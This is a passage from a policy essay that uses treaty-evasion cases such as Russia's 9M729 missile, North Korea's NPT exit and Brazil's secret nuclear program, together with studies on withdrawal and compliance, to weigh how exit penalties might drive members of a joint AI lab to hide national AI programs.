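The test program exploited an exception in the treaty. Either side could test a missile at a forbidden range from a fixed launcher on land if it intended to put the missile on ships or aircraft. Russia first fired the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to a range well beyond 500 kilometers. It then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher to a range under 500 kilometers. Each kind of test could look legal by itself, but together they let Russia test a mobile ground-launched missile with a forbidden range. Russia was also developing permitted missiles at the same site, which also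 helped hide the program.

Washington raised the missile with Moscow in 2013 and publicly declared a violation in July 2014. The Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* suggested that American intelligence might have taken six years to reach that conclusion because estimates of the missile's range varied widely. According to Coats, Russia denied everything and pressed for details that would reveal how the United States had found out. Russia did not admit the missile existed until Washington published its Russian name in late 2017, and then said its range was legal.

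The public case against Russia rests mostly on American intelligence. The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) summarized Russia's own accusations that the United States had broken the treaty with armed drones, missiles used as targets in defense tests, and a land-based launch system. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended that August.

American officials give different explanations for the secrecy. Rose thinks Russia wanted to avoid the political consequences of withdrawing, which would make an exit penalty the cause. Coats says Russia meant to keep the United States constrained while quietly building up its own force. Neither cites a Russian document, and Coats presents his explanation as an intelligence judgment.

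Russia may also have kept the program secret to avoid causing alarm. Coats believes Russia designed the missiles to hit important military and economic targets in Europe, and in the 1980s the Soviet military had greatly feared the American missiles stationed there. An open Russian program might have brought those missiles back. Ivanov said the purpose was to deter other neighbors, but that explains the secrecy less well, because a missile that China and Iran don't know about cannot deter them. Russia may have planned to reveal the missile once it was ready, or may have wanted it mainly for use in a war.

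### Keeping the others bound

A state that leaves a two-party treaty also frees its partner from the treaty's limits, while a state that cheats in secret escapes those limits and leaves its partner bound by them. Removing every penalty for withdrawal would not change this, because the loss of the partner's restraint results from leaving itself, not from a penalty anyone imposes.

In the model of complying, leaving and hiding, the partners' restraint is part of M, the value of membership. Suppose that leaving is free, that a hidden program is as useful as an open one, and that a state caught hiding loses its program and membership but incurs no further penalty. Hiding then beats leaving when

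(1 − q)M > qA + K.

With the earlier values of 100 for the program, 40 for membership and 10 for concealment, hiding is worth more to the state than leaving whenever the detection probability is below about 21 percent. At 10 percent, hiding has an expected value of 116 and leaving is worth 100, so the partners would have to pay the state more than 16 to make it leave openly.

The assumption that secrecy does not harm the program fits a weapon kept for wartime better than an AI model meant to earn revenue. It might also fit a model that a government uses for intelligence work or to speed up its own weapons research. A member of a joint AI lab could therefore have reason to hide such a model even if members could leave freely, as long as leaving would prompt the others to restart their own programs.

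A violator can keep benefiting even after it is discovered. The United States went on observing the INF Treaty for more than four years after it publicly accused Russia of violating it, so Russia kept its missile while the United States still held back. Pifer had advised staying in the treaty in 2014, arguing that an American withdrawal would remove Russia's legal limits and let Moscow blame Washington for the treaty's end. The Pentagon also had no plans at the time for land-based missiles of this range. Members of a joint lab could avoid this problem if their agreement let them respond in a measured way, such as by resuming some national work, without releasing the violator from its obligations.

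Russia proposed that both countries leave the treaty, which it would hardly have done if it mainly wanted to keep the United States bound. Rademaker, Rose and Pifer all thought that Moscow would be pleased if Washington ended the treaty. Most likely, Russia preferred to be free while the United States was bound, but would have accepted both being free if it could avoid the blame. If so, Coats and Rose each describe part of Russia's reasoning.

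### The political cost of leaving

Someone who believes that exit penalties cause hiding could reply that these agreements were easy to leave only in legal terms. The INF Treaty required just six months' notice, but a Russian withdrawal would have alarmed European governments and made Moscow responsible for ending a celebrated agreement, and such political damage is part of an exit penalty. The order of events partly supports this reply, because Russia asked for a shared exit, which would have spread the blame, and began flight tests after Washington refused. If the United States had agreed in 2005, Russia might have built the missile openly.

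The timing is too imprecise to settle the matter, because Rose and Coats both place the start of development around the time of the 2005 proposal, and Russia may have decided to cheat before it got an answer. Russia was also willing to accept the political damage of openly suspending its participation in the Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty, which limited tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons, in 2007. The United States had shown that a major power could leave an arms treaty by the rules when it withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Russian officials cited that example when they talked about leaving the INF Treaty.

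The reply can also become unfalsifiable. Almost any state with a hidden program would face some hostile reaction if it openly left the agreement forbidding that program. If every such reaction counts as an exit penalty, every hidden program seems to confirm the theory. A fairer measure is how much more harshly other countries would treat a state that left than one that ran the same program but had never joined. By this measure, the exit penalty was close to zero for whaling and probably low for biological weapons, since most of the alarm over Soviet anthrax would have been about the weapon rather than the withdrawal. The penalty for leaving the INF Treaty may have been substantial.

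These cases show that governments sometimes hide programs even when leaving an agreement carries no heavy penalty but, like the nuclear cases, they can't show how often. All three also involve Moscow, where secrecy was routine. The Biological Weapons Convention had 183 members by 2021, and nobody has shown that any other member ran a secret program on the Soviet scale. Hidden programs might still be more common where leaving is heavily penalized, and finding out would require comparing many treaties.

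## States that left openly, and national programs beside joint projects

Some governments that wanted a capability of their own gave notice and left. Japan did this twice, leaving a naval treaty in the 1930s and the whaling commission in 2019. North Korea also left the NPT openly, although only after years of hiding its nuclear weapons work. Members of joint development projects have often kept national programs alongside the shared one, as Brazil did secretly and France did openly. Those projects are the closest parallels to a joint AI lab, because the partners were building something together rather than only promising not to build it.

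### Japan's two exits

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five that the United States and Britain each kept, and limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. On 29 December 1934 Japan gave notice under Article XXIII that it was ending the treaty (reprinted in *Chronik der Staatsverträge*, 1935). The limits would stay in force until the end of 1936 and then lapse for everyone. Hirosi Saito, Japan's ambassador in Washington, explained in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that his government wanted to abolish the ratio system and so could not let the treaty continue.

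Leaving carried almost no penalty for Japan. In a public statement, the United States pointed out that two years remained for negotiation. An American official argued in a telegram against condemning Japan for "something she has a legal right to do." The State Department's Office of the Historian has published both documents.

Japan could not have got what it wanted by building in secret. The ratio publicly marked it as lower in rank, and only a public act could end that. A larger fleet would also have been hard to hide for long, since battleships take years to build. But leaving also freed the United States to build more, and it could easily outbuild Japan. The navy minister addressed this problem in secret testimony to parliament, which an American naval attaché obtained in 1936. According to NavWeaps, a naval history website, he expected that freedom to design better ships would make equal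 numbers unnecessary.

The navy had started designing such ships before the notice. The naval staff secretly decided in August 1934 to plan four very powerful battleships, according to Navires et Histoire des Marines du Monde's *Les cuirassés de la classe "Yamato"*. The University of Tokyo's Yuzuru Hiraga Digital Archive holds a top-secret study of the largest battleship that Japanese yards could launch, with the same date in its title. Navypedia gives a total of 24 designs from 1934 and 1935, each between 49,000 and 68,000 tons. The designers assumed that American battleships would have to fit through the Panama Canal's locks, so a big enough Japanese ship would have no equal.

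None of this broke the treaty, which limited ships but not designs. Japan laid down the first of the new battleships, the *Yamato*, in November 1937, ten months after the limits lapsed.

After the notice, other governments knew that Japan would build, but they had to guess what. In February 1936 the United Press Association's *Secret Building* relayed a London report that Japan was planning surprise construction for when the treaty ended. That year the American attaché reported that Japan had designs for ships of 45,000 to 55,000 tons. But the Japanese navy disguised the *Yamato*'s 18.1-inch guns as a "special type" of 16-inch gun. In October 1942, with the ship already in service, American naval intelligence still put it at 35,000 tons. According to NavWeaps, analysts did not accept its true size and armament until 1944.

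Japan was therefore open about leaving the naval treaty but secretive about the program that followed. A state that gave notice to a joint AI lab might do the same, and a long notice period would give it time to prepare its first training run. The naval treaty, however, had nothing like the exit inspections in Article XV of the superintelligence treaty.

Japan left the International Whaling Commission openly and faced milder consequences. It announced its exit in December 2018, left the following June and resumed commercial whaling the next day, but only in its own waters. Other governments protested without imposing any serious penalty. Secrecy would have made little sense because Japan wanted to sell the meat in shops and defend whaling as a legitimate industry.

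### How North Korea left the NPT

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not accept full inspections until 1992. Inspectors soon found that their samples did not match North Korea's account of how much plutonium it had made, and the IAEA asked to see two undeclared sites. On 25 February 1993, according to an account on a United Nations website, the IAEA board gave North Korea three months to comply. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal under Article X on 12 March. The board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement on 1 April, and in May the Security Council invited it to meet its obligations.

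On 11 June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, the United States persuaded North Korea to suspend it. North Korea agreed to normal inspections of the seven sites it had declared, which left the disputed ones closed. Giving notice had let it escape detection. In the model, leaving and hiding are alternatives, but North Korea turned to leaving when hiding was about to fail. The threat to leave also worked as voice. Under a 1994 agreement with Washington, North Korea froze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors.

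In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. They said its diplomats had admitted this, which Pyongyang denied. The 1994 agreement collapsed, and North Korea expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, effective the next day. North Korea argued that it had already given all but one day of the required three months' notice in 1993, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Chronology*. Counting three months from the January announcement, the withdrawal would have taken effect on 10 April. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, recorded that this date passed with little diplomatic reaction.

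The heavier penalties came years later, when the Security Council imposed sanctions after North Korea's nuclear tests in 2006 and 2009 (International Peace Institute, 2010). By then North Korea had the weapons it had left the treaty to get. In the model's terms, E′, the exit penalty for a state that is nearly ready, was low enough in 2003 to make leaving worthwhile.

North Korea is the clearest case of a state that hid a program first and left later, but its hidden uranium enrichment program probably contributed less to its first bomb than that sequence suggests. The plutonium for the 2006 test came from the Yongbyon complex, where inspectors had monitored sealed reactor fuel since 1994, and leaving let North Korea break the seals. Enrichment gave it another route to a bomb. North Korea showed a modern centrifuge plant to visiting American scientists in 2010, but how far the work had got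 by 2002 remains disputed. Partners in a joint AI lab should therefore worry about declared assets as well as secret ones. A member that hosts part of the lab's computing could seize those chips on the day it leaves, without having hidden anything.

A joint lab's exit clause could at least avoid the gap that North Korea exploited. It could provide that a suspended withdrawal notice lapses, so that the full notice period starts again, and that no withdrawal takes effect while the member is refusing an inspection. Neither rule would physically stop a determined state, but both would make an early departure a clear breach, so the partners could agree on a response more easily.

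### Brazil's safeguarded and secret programs

On 27 June 1975 Brazil and West Germany signed an agreement to build nuclear power stations. Bandarra (2021), in *From Bonn with love*, puts the number at eight, and the Carnegie Endowment puts it at ten. West Germany would also train Brazilian staff and transfer the technology for the whole fuel cycle, including the jet nozzle, a still experimental method of enriching uranium. The IAEA would inspect whatever came from West Germany. *Brazilian Navy Nuclear Program*, an online encyclopedia entry, notes that facilities outside the deal were exempt. Brazil had not joined the NPT, so it had no general duty to open them to inspectors.

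A Wilson Center publication concludes that Brazil's government wanted the technology only for civilian purposes at that time. Washington still saw a serious proliferation risk and pressed West Germany to restrict what it transferred. According to another Wilson Center publication, President Ernesto Geisel responded to the weakening of the joint program by authorizing a covert parallel program in late 1978. The covert program was meant to master the fuel cycle outside international safeguards.

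Each of the armed services took a different technical route. According to a Federation of American Scientists page preserved on acamedia.info, the navy worked on centrifuge enrichment, the air force on laser enrichment, and the army on a gas-graphite reactor, a type suited to making plutonium. The Carnegie Endowment says the program also allegedly included weapons design. Meanwhile, the German agreement had produced little after 15 years except an unfinished reactor and an enrichment method that did not work.

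#### What passed between them

*Brazil's First Steps Toward Nuclear Weapons* (2004), by the commercial intelligence firm RANE, says Brazil's government secretly gave the military project technology it had obtained from West Germany. RANE dates the military project to 1975 rather than 1978. If this account is right, Brazil is a direct warning for a joint AI lab, because the secret program learned from the shared one.

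The joint program probably did not pass much technology to the military one, because West Germany was supplying the jet nozzle while the navy and air force worked on centrifuges and lasers. According to a Wilson Center account of the 1975 agreement, Brazil also bought material and know-how on the international market and cooperated with other developing countries, including Iraq. General training would have transferred more easily, because Brazil had few nuclear specialists and both programs needed them, but this is an inference, not a documented transfer. The staff of an AI lab could take much more knowledge with them.

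#### How it came out

Journalists and a change of government, rather than the inspections that came with the German deal, exposed the parallel program. Military rule ended in 1985, and in 1986 the newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo* reported that the air force had dug a deep shaft in the Amazon, apparently for a nuclear test. In 1987 President José Sarney announced that Brazil had learned to enrich uranium. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Brazil gave up its weapons program after adopting a new constitution in 1988, then set up a joint inspection agency with Argentina. Safeguards on all of Brazil's nuclear facilities took effect in March 1994.

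Exit penalties explain little of Brazil's decision to start a secret program. The German agreement left Brazil free to work on its own, and Brazil would have gained nothing by cancelling it. Brazil started a second program because the shared one was failing to deliver, partly because of pressure from an outside country. It probably kept the second program secret because that country would have tried to stop it too. In the model, M had fallen while A had not. A joint AI lab could recreate these conditions if it promised members full access to its models and then withheld the most capable ones for security reasons.

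### France and the shared fighters

In 1983 the air forces of Britain, France, West Germany, Italy and Spain began planning a fighter together. An earlier attempt had collapsed in 1981, partly over who would lead and whose engine to use. Throughout the talks, the French company Dassault kept developing its own aircraft, the ACX, which became the Rafale. Similar work also led to a British-funded experimental aircraft that flew in 1986, according to Ritchie (2025) in *Eurofighter Typhoon*, an official history for the Royal Air Force.

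All the negotiating partners knew about France's ACX. In May 1983 Britain's procurement chief feared that if the national programs got too far ahead, all the partners would end up committed to them. By March 1985 the British ambassador in Paris was reporting that France was using the negotiations to develop the ACX until it could offer the aircraft to the others. Dassault refused to share technical information until the governments committed to a project it would lead.

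The two sides were close on the aircraft's weight. In June Germany proposed a compromise of 9.5 tonnes plus an allowance of a quarter of a tonne, which met the British figure. But France also wanted a smaller engine, built by its own industry, and an aircraft that could fly from carriers. It also asked for a design office in Paris and a French technical director. The British defence secretary, Michael Heseltine, thought this amounted to French control.

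France left that summer, in July according to IRSEM's *27 mars 1994 : vol inaugural de l'Eurofighter 2000 Typhoon* (2025) and on 1 August according to *L'European Fighter Aircraft* (2010). It left openly and paid no exit penalty. The other four built the Eurofighter Typhoon, which first flew in March 1994 and has competed with the Rafale for export orders. Heseltine had argued that a national fighter would cost 15 to 20 percent more to develop than a shared one, though Ritchie doubts how much of that saving survived the delays and paperwork of collaboration.

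The ACX harmed the joint project by giving France less reason to compromise, as Bednar's model of federations predicts for a member with a good alternative. But because France was developing it openly, the other partners had warning that a secret program would not have given them, and they had time to prepare. In early June 1985 the aerospace companies of the other four countries told their ministers that they already agreed on most of the specifications and could proceed without France.

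#### The end of the joint fighter in 2026

Much the same dispute has now ended a second joint fighter project. France and Germany, later joined by Spain, planned the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) as a new combat aircraft with accompanying drones and a data network. A 2019 agreement gave Dassault the lead on the aircraft and Airbus the lead on the drones and the network. UA.News' *Pistorius links FCAS collapse to industrial disputes* reports that the companies then fought over management, the division of work and intellectual property. France again needed an aircraft that could land on a carrier, and this time it also needed the aircraft to carry nuclear weapons.

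A German official confirmed on 8 June that France and Germany had given up their shared fighter jet (Brussels Signal, *France and Germany scrap joint fighter jet in blow to European defence*, 2026). In a statement included in SLDinfo's *From Fighter to Cloud*, the Élysée attributed the decision to the German authorities, who no longer thought they could put more pressure on the companies. President Macron confirmed the halt in July, but work on the data network continues.

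France is again building its own fighter, which it wants in service by 2040. The head of its air force told parliament in October that France's work within FCAS, including research on stealth, drones and communications, would not be lost, according to UA.News' *France to develop Rafale successor independently after FCAS closure*.

Germany has had more trouble finding a replacement. Airbus and seven German companies formed a group in June to develop a fighter, and in November the works council at an Airbus plant in Bavaria demanded that Berlin approve a national aircraft at once. Libertad Digital's *El comité de Airbus Alemania presiona a su Gobierno* (2026) reports that the council opposes joining the British, Italian and Japanese program because the founders have already divided the main work. Italy has offered Germany observer status in that program as a first step, according to El Español's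 *Italia reitera su apoyo a Alemania* (2026). Chancellor Merz said on 30 November that the program was one of two alternatives under consideration, according to Yeni Şafak's *Merz says Germany, Italy will discuss sixth-generation fighter jet program* (2026). Germany expects to decide in the first quarter of 2027.

Chatham House's *The FCAS fighter jet looks like it's dead* (2026) counted four next-generation fighter programs under way, with perhaps a fifth to come, and warned that Europe might repeat the duplication of the 1980s and 1990s. Duplicating fighter programs mostly wastes money, but if several members of a joint AI lab each built their own frontier model, the lab could also lose its ability to slow development.

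### Letting members declare their own programs

As the fighter projects suggest, a joint AI lab could let each member run its own declared program, up to a limit, instead of banning national work and then searching for it. MacAskill's licensing rule is a version of this.

The earlier model gives a rough idea of how much such permission would have to be worth. In its main example, with a fixed penalty of 30 for being caught, hiding is worth 58 to a dissatisfied member and complying is worth 40. Suppose a declared program adds D to the value of complying but nothing to the value of hiding, because a successful secret program would make the declared one redundant. The member then prefers complying once D exceeds 18.

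With D at 20, complying is worth 60, but small side effects of the declared program could change the member's choice. The program gives the member trained staff and an innocent reason to buy chips, which would both help a secret program. If that lowered the cost of concealment from 10 to 5, hiding would be worth 63 and the member would cheat. The declared program could also make leaving easier, as the ACX did for France. If the exit penalty fell below 40, the member would leave openly. And if everyone's national programs reduced the value of membership from 40 to 30, D would have to exceed 21 instead of 18.

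Permitted work can provide cover for banned work, as Russia's 9M729 tests showed. Inspectors would have to check that a declared AI program stayed within its limit, which is harder than confirming that a country has no large training runs at all. But they would know which buildings to visit and whom to question.

Permission also removes the motive for secrecy only when the member can do what it wants within the limit. A government could openly build a model in its own language, or one its civil servants can use without sending data abroad, but a government that wants a frontier model no partner can switch off would still have to hide it or leave. Legal permission may not be enough even for work within the rules. Brazil's agreement with Germany did not forbid the parallel program, and Brazil hid it anyway. Partners and any powerful outsiders would also have to tolerate the declared programs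 in practice.

The right limit depends on why the members want a joint lab. A cost-sharing project like EFAI can let its members build whatever they like and lose only some efficiency. In MacAskill's project, declared programs near the frontier would undo the monopoly unless any decision to halt work also applied to them. A member that wanted independence might not accept a license on those terms.

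## What statistical studies show about exit costs and evasion

To learn how often heavy exit penalties lead members to cheat in secret, researchers need to compare many members of many agreements, including those that complied. Political scientists have such data on open withdrawals and their consequences, but far less on hidden violations.

### How often states leave

Using mainly the records of treaty offices, Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004. From 1975 onward, a state left such a treaty about once every ten days. Helfer also counted 32,021 ratifications over the full period, or about 21 for every withdrawal. Only 191 of the 5,416 treaties concluded after 1945 had lost a member through withdrawal.

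Many of these departures had little political importance. Governments sometimes withdraw from obsolete treaties, and ratifying a revised labor convention can automatically end a state's membership in the old one. Motives are rarely recorded, so the total includes both routine exits and exits over real disputes.

Helfer also left out treaties that forbid withdrawal or have no withdrawal clause, which would be the most useful ones here. He does describe some governments that left such agreements anyway. The Soviet Union and eight allies left the World Health Organization around 1950, and Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965. They left openly, came back within a few years, and went along with the pretense that they had only stopped participating for a while. The lack of a legal exit did not push these governments to act in secret, though leaving anyway also had few consequences for them.

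International organizations are more like a joint AI lab than treaties in general are. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) summarizes a dataset of 534 organizations with a secretariat, regular meetings and at least three member states. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas searched news reports for departures, then checked archives and other sources. They found 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year worldwide, with no upward trend. About half of the states that left later rejoined, and governments did not carry out about 90 percent of their threats to leave.

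These figures fit Hirschman's idea that the threat to leave gives force to a complaint. States were more likely to withdraw when their preferences had drifted away from those of other members, and when they were losing power and expected to have less leverage later. A state that is gaining power has reason to wait, so the member of a joint AI lab whose own industry was catching up fastest might be the least likely to give notice of withdrawal, even if it was also running a covert program.

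von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found no systematic link between tough enforcement and withdrawal. At first sight this is reassuring, since strict organizations don't seem to drive their members out. But members that resent strict rules might stay and evade them, or might never have joined, and a dataset of withdrawals would look the same either way.

### What leaving costs

Schmidt (2023), in *Damaged Relations*, measured one part of the exit penalty, the willingness of other states to make agreements with a state that has left a treaty. He collected data on ratifications of and withdrawals from 2,579 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2010. He concentrated on 222 cases in which one state left first and the others remained bound, to avoid counting departures that followed another state's.

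For each withdrawal, Schmidt counted how many of the leaver's existing treaties other states joined each year. He compared members of the abandoned treaty with non-members that had similar trade, power, political systems and earlier cooperation with the leaver. The two groups had joined treaties at similar rates before the withdrawal. Over the next seven years, members joined 7.9 percent fewer than expected from the comparison with non-members, while non-members did not noticeably change their behavior. For a typical treaty with about 25 members, that means 339 ratifications over seven years instead of 368.

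The effect was larger when the withdrawal attracted more attention. After withdrawals from economic and security treaties, it also spread to cooperation on other subjects. Because only nine of the 222 cases involved security treaties, Schmidt also examined France's 1966 departure from the NATO agreement on the legal status of allied forces. France's allies knew the departure was coming, but they still reacted angrily and looked for ways to punish France.

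The broader costs of leaving seem to follow the same pattern. *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) reports that states that leave international organizations get worse ratings for political risk and investor confidence, and are less likely to win a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. The material losses from leaving economic organizations were limited on average. One reason given in the paper is that states choose which organizations to leave. If the states with the most to lose stay, the average loss among those that leave will understate what the others would have lost by leaving.

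A drop of about 8 percent in new treaties is a mild penalty compared with handing over every large chip cluster, as Article XV would require. The available data therefore come mostly from agreements that states can leave with little penalty. Few have exit terms harsh enough to test the part of the model in which states switch from leaving to hiding.

Schmidt's data also omit states that stopped complying without giving notice. He can therefore compare states that left with members that kept complying, but not with states that cheated, so the concealment surcharge remains unmeasured.

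### Who starts a secret nuclear program

The best evidence on secret violations comes from nuclear weapons, because historians have spent decades reconstructing who tried to build them. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Nicholas Miller examined countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000. He argued that American sanctions look ineffective because people judge them by the states that have already started a weapons program, which are mostly isolated and have little to lose. Since the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws that made the threat of sanctions credible, states that depended heavily on the United States for trade or security have been less likely to start a program.

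Miller found that most dependent states complied, which counts against a simple claim that dependence drives states into covert programs. But the threat he studied applied to building a bomb, whether the state built it as a treaty member or after leaving, so it raised the penalty for a covert program as well as for leaving. The model also predicts compliance under that arrangement, provided the penalty is high enough.

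The timing fits South Korea well but Taiwan less well. Both started their programs before Congress acted, but Taiwan's scientists tried again in the 1980s, when the threat was supposed to be credible. States that depended on the United States also usually had its protection, which gave them less reason to want a bomb. Miller's statistics can't fully distinguish states that feared losing that protection from states that were satisfied with it.

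Miller also argues, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), that civilian reactors make a parallel weapons program easier to detect and give a country more to lose from sanctions, though he accepts that they give it useful skills. This bears on whether a joint lab should let its members run declared AI programs of their own, which might likewise expose a member to more scrutiny as well as giving it cover for a covert program. Which effect is stronger would depend on how closely outsiders could watch the declared work. A chip seller also loses its leverage over the buyer on delivery, unlike a foreign supplier of reactor fuel.

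In *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions*, Jeffrey Kaplow (2014) observes that compliance with a treaty changes even while its design stays the same, so good design alone cannot explain why states comply. He argues that governments are unsure how well an agreement will work and learn from its record. Years with few violations make a member more likely to comply, and evidence of widespread cheating makes it more likely to cheat.

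He later tested this theory on the weapons programs of NPT members and traced the same reasoning in Japan's periodic debates about acquiring nuclear weapons. Kaplow (2022) reports in the *Compliance* chapter of *Signing Away the Bomb* that the statistical tests support the theory.

If the same is true of a joint AI lab, the discovery of one covert program would make others more likely. Hidden programs could then surge even if the exit terms stayed the same, and a researcher who ignored the discovery might wrongly attribute the surge to the exit penalty.

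Kaplow's tests concern compliance, and he doesn't relate it to the price of leaving. The NPT could hardly support such a test anyway. As CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes, North Korea was the only state to withdraw in the treaty's first 50 years. (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research organization in Washington.)

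Researchers also can't tell from a treaty's text what penalty a cheater will face. Kaplow (2015), in *Selective Enforcement and Revealed Preferences in International Security Organizations*, points out that enforcement is nearly always up to the state doing the punishing, so some violators face sanctions or even military attack while others do not. Two members of the same treaty can therefore expect very different treatment for the same kind of secret program.

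### Three strikes in California

No dataset on states shows what happens when the penalty for a lesser offense rises to match the penalty for a worse one. The closest evidence comes from California's "three strikes" law, which from 1994 required a sentence of 25 years to life for any third felony if the offender's first two had been serious or violent. A third-time offender could receive much the same sentence for a theft as for a violent robbery, so the law largely removed marginal deterrence for this group.

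In *I'd Rather Be Hanged for a Sheep than a Lamb* (2008), the economist Radha Iyengar used criminal records to study California's three-strikes law. She estimated that the law reduced criminal activity by 20 percent among people who faced a second strike and by 28 percent among those who faced a third. But in the third-strike group, the probability of committing a violent crime rose by 9 percentage points. The law also led some offenders to commit their crimes in neighboring states with milder penalties.

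Both main effects match the model of the joint lab, in which a higher exit penalty leads some members that want to leave to comply and others to run covert programs. The movement across state lines may also have a parallel, because a member could place its covert program in a country that never joined.

It is less clear whether violent crime increased overall. If the 9 points describe the mix of crimes among those who still offended, part of the change may come from who stopped. People inclined to commit minor thefts may have been the easiest to deter, which would leave a more violent group even if nobody switched to a worse crime. Because total offenses fell 28 percent, a 9-point rise in the violent share would mean more violent crimes only if that share started below about 23 percent.

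Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok's *Does Three Strikes Deter?* (2007) compared people convicted of a second strike with people tried for one but convicted of a lesser offense. It found that the law cut felony arrests among those with two strikes by 17 to 20 percent, which supports Iyengar's finding of deterrence but is a smaller effect than hers. Thomas Marvell and Carlisle Moody's *The Lethal Effects of Three-Strikes Laws* (2001) found little sign of deterrence in the 24 states with such laws. Marvell and Moody associated the laws with 10 to 12 percent more homicides in the short run and 23 to 29 percent more in the long run. They attributed the increase to a few offenders killing victims and witnesses to avoid being identified.

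That explanation is the closest thing to hiding in this literature, since the offender commits a worse crime to escape detection for a lesser one. But the estimates are hard to take at face value because many of the states hardly used their laws. Iyengar's study of the state that used its law most is better evidence, and it supports the narrower claim that when penalties are nearly equal, some people choose the worse offense, while a larger number may give up offending.

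The proportions can't be applied to governments. California's courts sentenced thousands of people under rules that every defendant's lawyer could explain, whereas a government considering a secret AI program would face a few partners that might decide to overlook the program.

### Undiscovered programs

A study of exit penalties and covert programs could count only the programs that someone has discovered. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes the trouble this causes even in research on nuclear weapons. Scholars disagree about which states had programs and when those programs began and ended, including when Iraq's began. So few states built a bomb that recoding a few events can reverse a finding.

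The missing programs matter more because some kinds of members seem more likely to be caught than others. South Korea and Taiwan, for example, depended on the United States, which made leaving costly and also made them easier to watch. Suppose that 100 members face heavy exit penalties, 10 of them hide programs, and their partners find 8. Another 100 face light penalties, 15 of them hide programs, and their partners find 5. Someone who counted only the discovered programs would conclude that heavy penalties encourage hiding, even though fewer of the members facing heavy penalties hid programs in this example.

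The small number of cases is also a problem. Suppose 10 percent of members hide programs under heavy penalties and 5 percent do under light ones. By the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need about 435 members in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If half the programs were never discovered, the researcher would need about 900 in each group. The NPT has fewer than 200 members in total. Combining many treaties would help less than the larger number of cases suggests, because the same governments belong to most of them.

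### States choose their treaties

States also choose which agreements to join and help write the terms. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) explained why this makes high compliance rates misleading. They imagined a school board member who cuts the budget for orchestra rehearsals, then attends 15 concerts to count the mistakes. She hears no more mistakes than in a district that made no cuts and decides that rehearsals are useless, but her orchestras may have switched to easier music.

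Governments can also choose agreements that are easy to keep. Downs and colleagues define the depth of an agreement as how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done. A shallow agreement needs little enforcement because a state gains almost nothing by cheating. In their example, two countries with tariffs of 100 percent agree to lower them, and each punishes cheating by raising its own tariffs again. Two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a cut of 5 percent. Permanent retaliation can sustain a cut of only about 37 percent, because with larger cuts the temptation to cheat is too strong.

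A joint AI lab would be a shallow commitment for some members and a deep one for others. A country that could never afford a frontier model gives up little by promising not to build one, while the United States or China would give up a great deal. The danger comes from members like these two, but an overall compliance rate would mostly reflect the countries that gave up little.

In *Insuring the weak*, Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans analyzed international organizations created between 1945 and 2014 and found that withdrawal clauses are more common where members decide by majority or weighted votes than where every member has a veto. They argue that weak states demand the right to leave as insurance against being outvoted. They also warn that an unused clause may still have an effect, because stronger members may restrain themselves to keep weaker ones from invoking it.

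This pattern would distort a simple comparison of organizations. Hirschman's theory predicts that members who keep losing votes are the most likely to hide programs, and Daßler and colleagues show that such members are more likely to have an easy way out. Organizations that are easy to leave might then have a lot of hidden cheating because of their voting rules, and this would mask any benefit of easy exit. The selection effect Helfer described, in which hard-to-leave agreements attract unusually committed members, could also produce this error.

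### What a direct test would need

No published study appears to examine whether agreements that are harder to leave are secretly violated more often, so Helfer's warning about onerous exit terms is still a hypothesis.

To test whether heavy exit penalties push members into covert programs, researchers would need data on each member of each agreement in each year. They would have to estimate what the member would lose by leaving, including trade and protection as well as any penalties written in the treaty. They would also need to estimate its chance of being caught cheating, the likely punishment, how often it had lost important votes, and how much it wanted the forbidden capability. They would have to include states that refused to join to show how selective the membership was.

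Hidden violations would be the hardest to measure. Researchers could limit the study to governments whose archives have since opened, so that they could identify cheats about as reliably as loyal members. They could also choose policy areas where physical evidence reveals cheating regardless of what governments report. For example, air samples can reveal banned industrial gases, and surveys of fish stocks can show that fleets caught more than they declared.

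The most convincing evidence would come from agreements that changed their exit terms but kept their other rules. A researcher could compare violations before and after such a change with those in a similar body whose exit terms stayed the same. UNESCO made such a change after Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland walked out in the 1950s. Helfer records that the United States won an amendment allowing members to withdraw. The European Union gained an explicit withdrawal clause in 2009. Neither example is ideal, because UNESCO imposes few duties worth breaking in secret and the EU changed many other rules at the same time.

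Laboratory games could fill part of the gap. Players would choose between complying, leaving and hiding, while the experimenter randomly varied the exit penalty and recorded every hidden choice. This would show whether people switch from leaving to hiding at roughly the penalties the model predicts. However, the stakes would be only a few dollars, and players would face no pressure from generals, voters or rivals.

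## How likely a hidden AI program is to be found

No treaty yet forbids a national frontier AI program, so there is no record of hidden ones from which to calculate a detection rate. Any estimate of how likely one is to be found has to start from what it would need (chips, buildings, electricity and people) and how well outsiders can see each of these.

A rough estimate of the detection probability is still useful. In the earlier model, with a penalty of 30 for being caught, a member that keeps 70 percent of its program's value in secret does better by complying once partners have more than about a 43 percent chance of finding the program. For a member that keeps only 30 percent, a 20 percent chance is enough. A 50 percent chance can therefore deter both members, while a 10 percent chance can deter neither.

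### How large the program has to be

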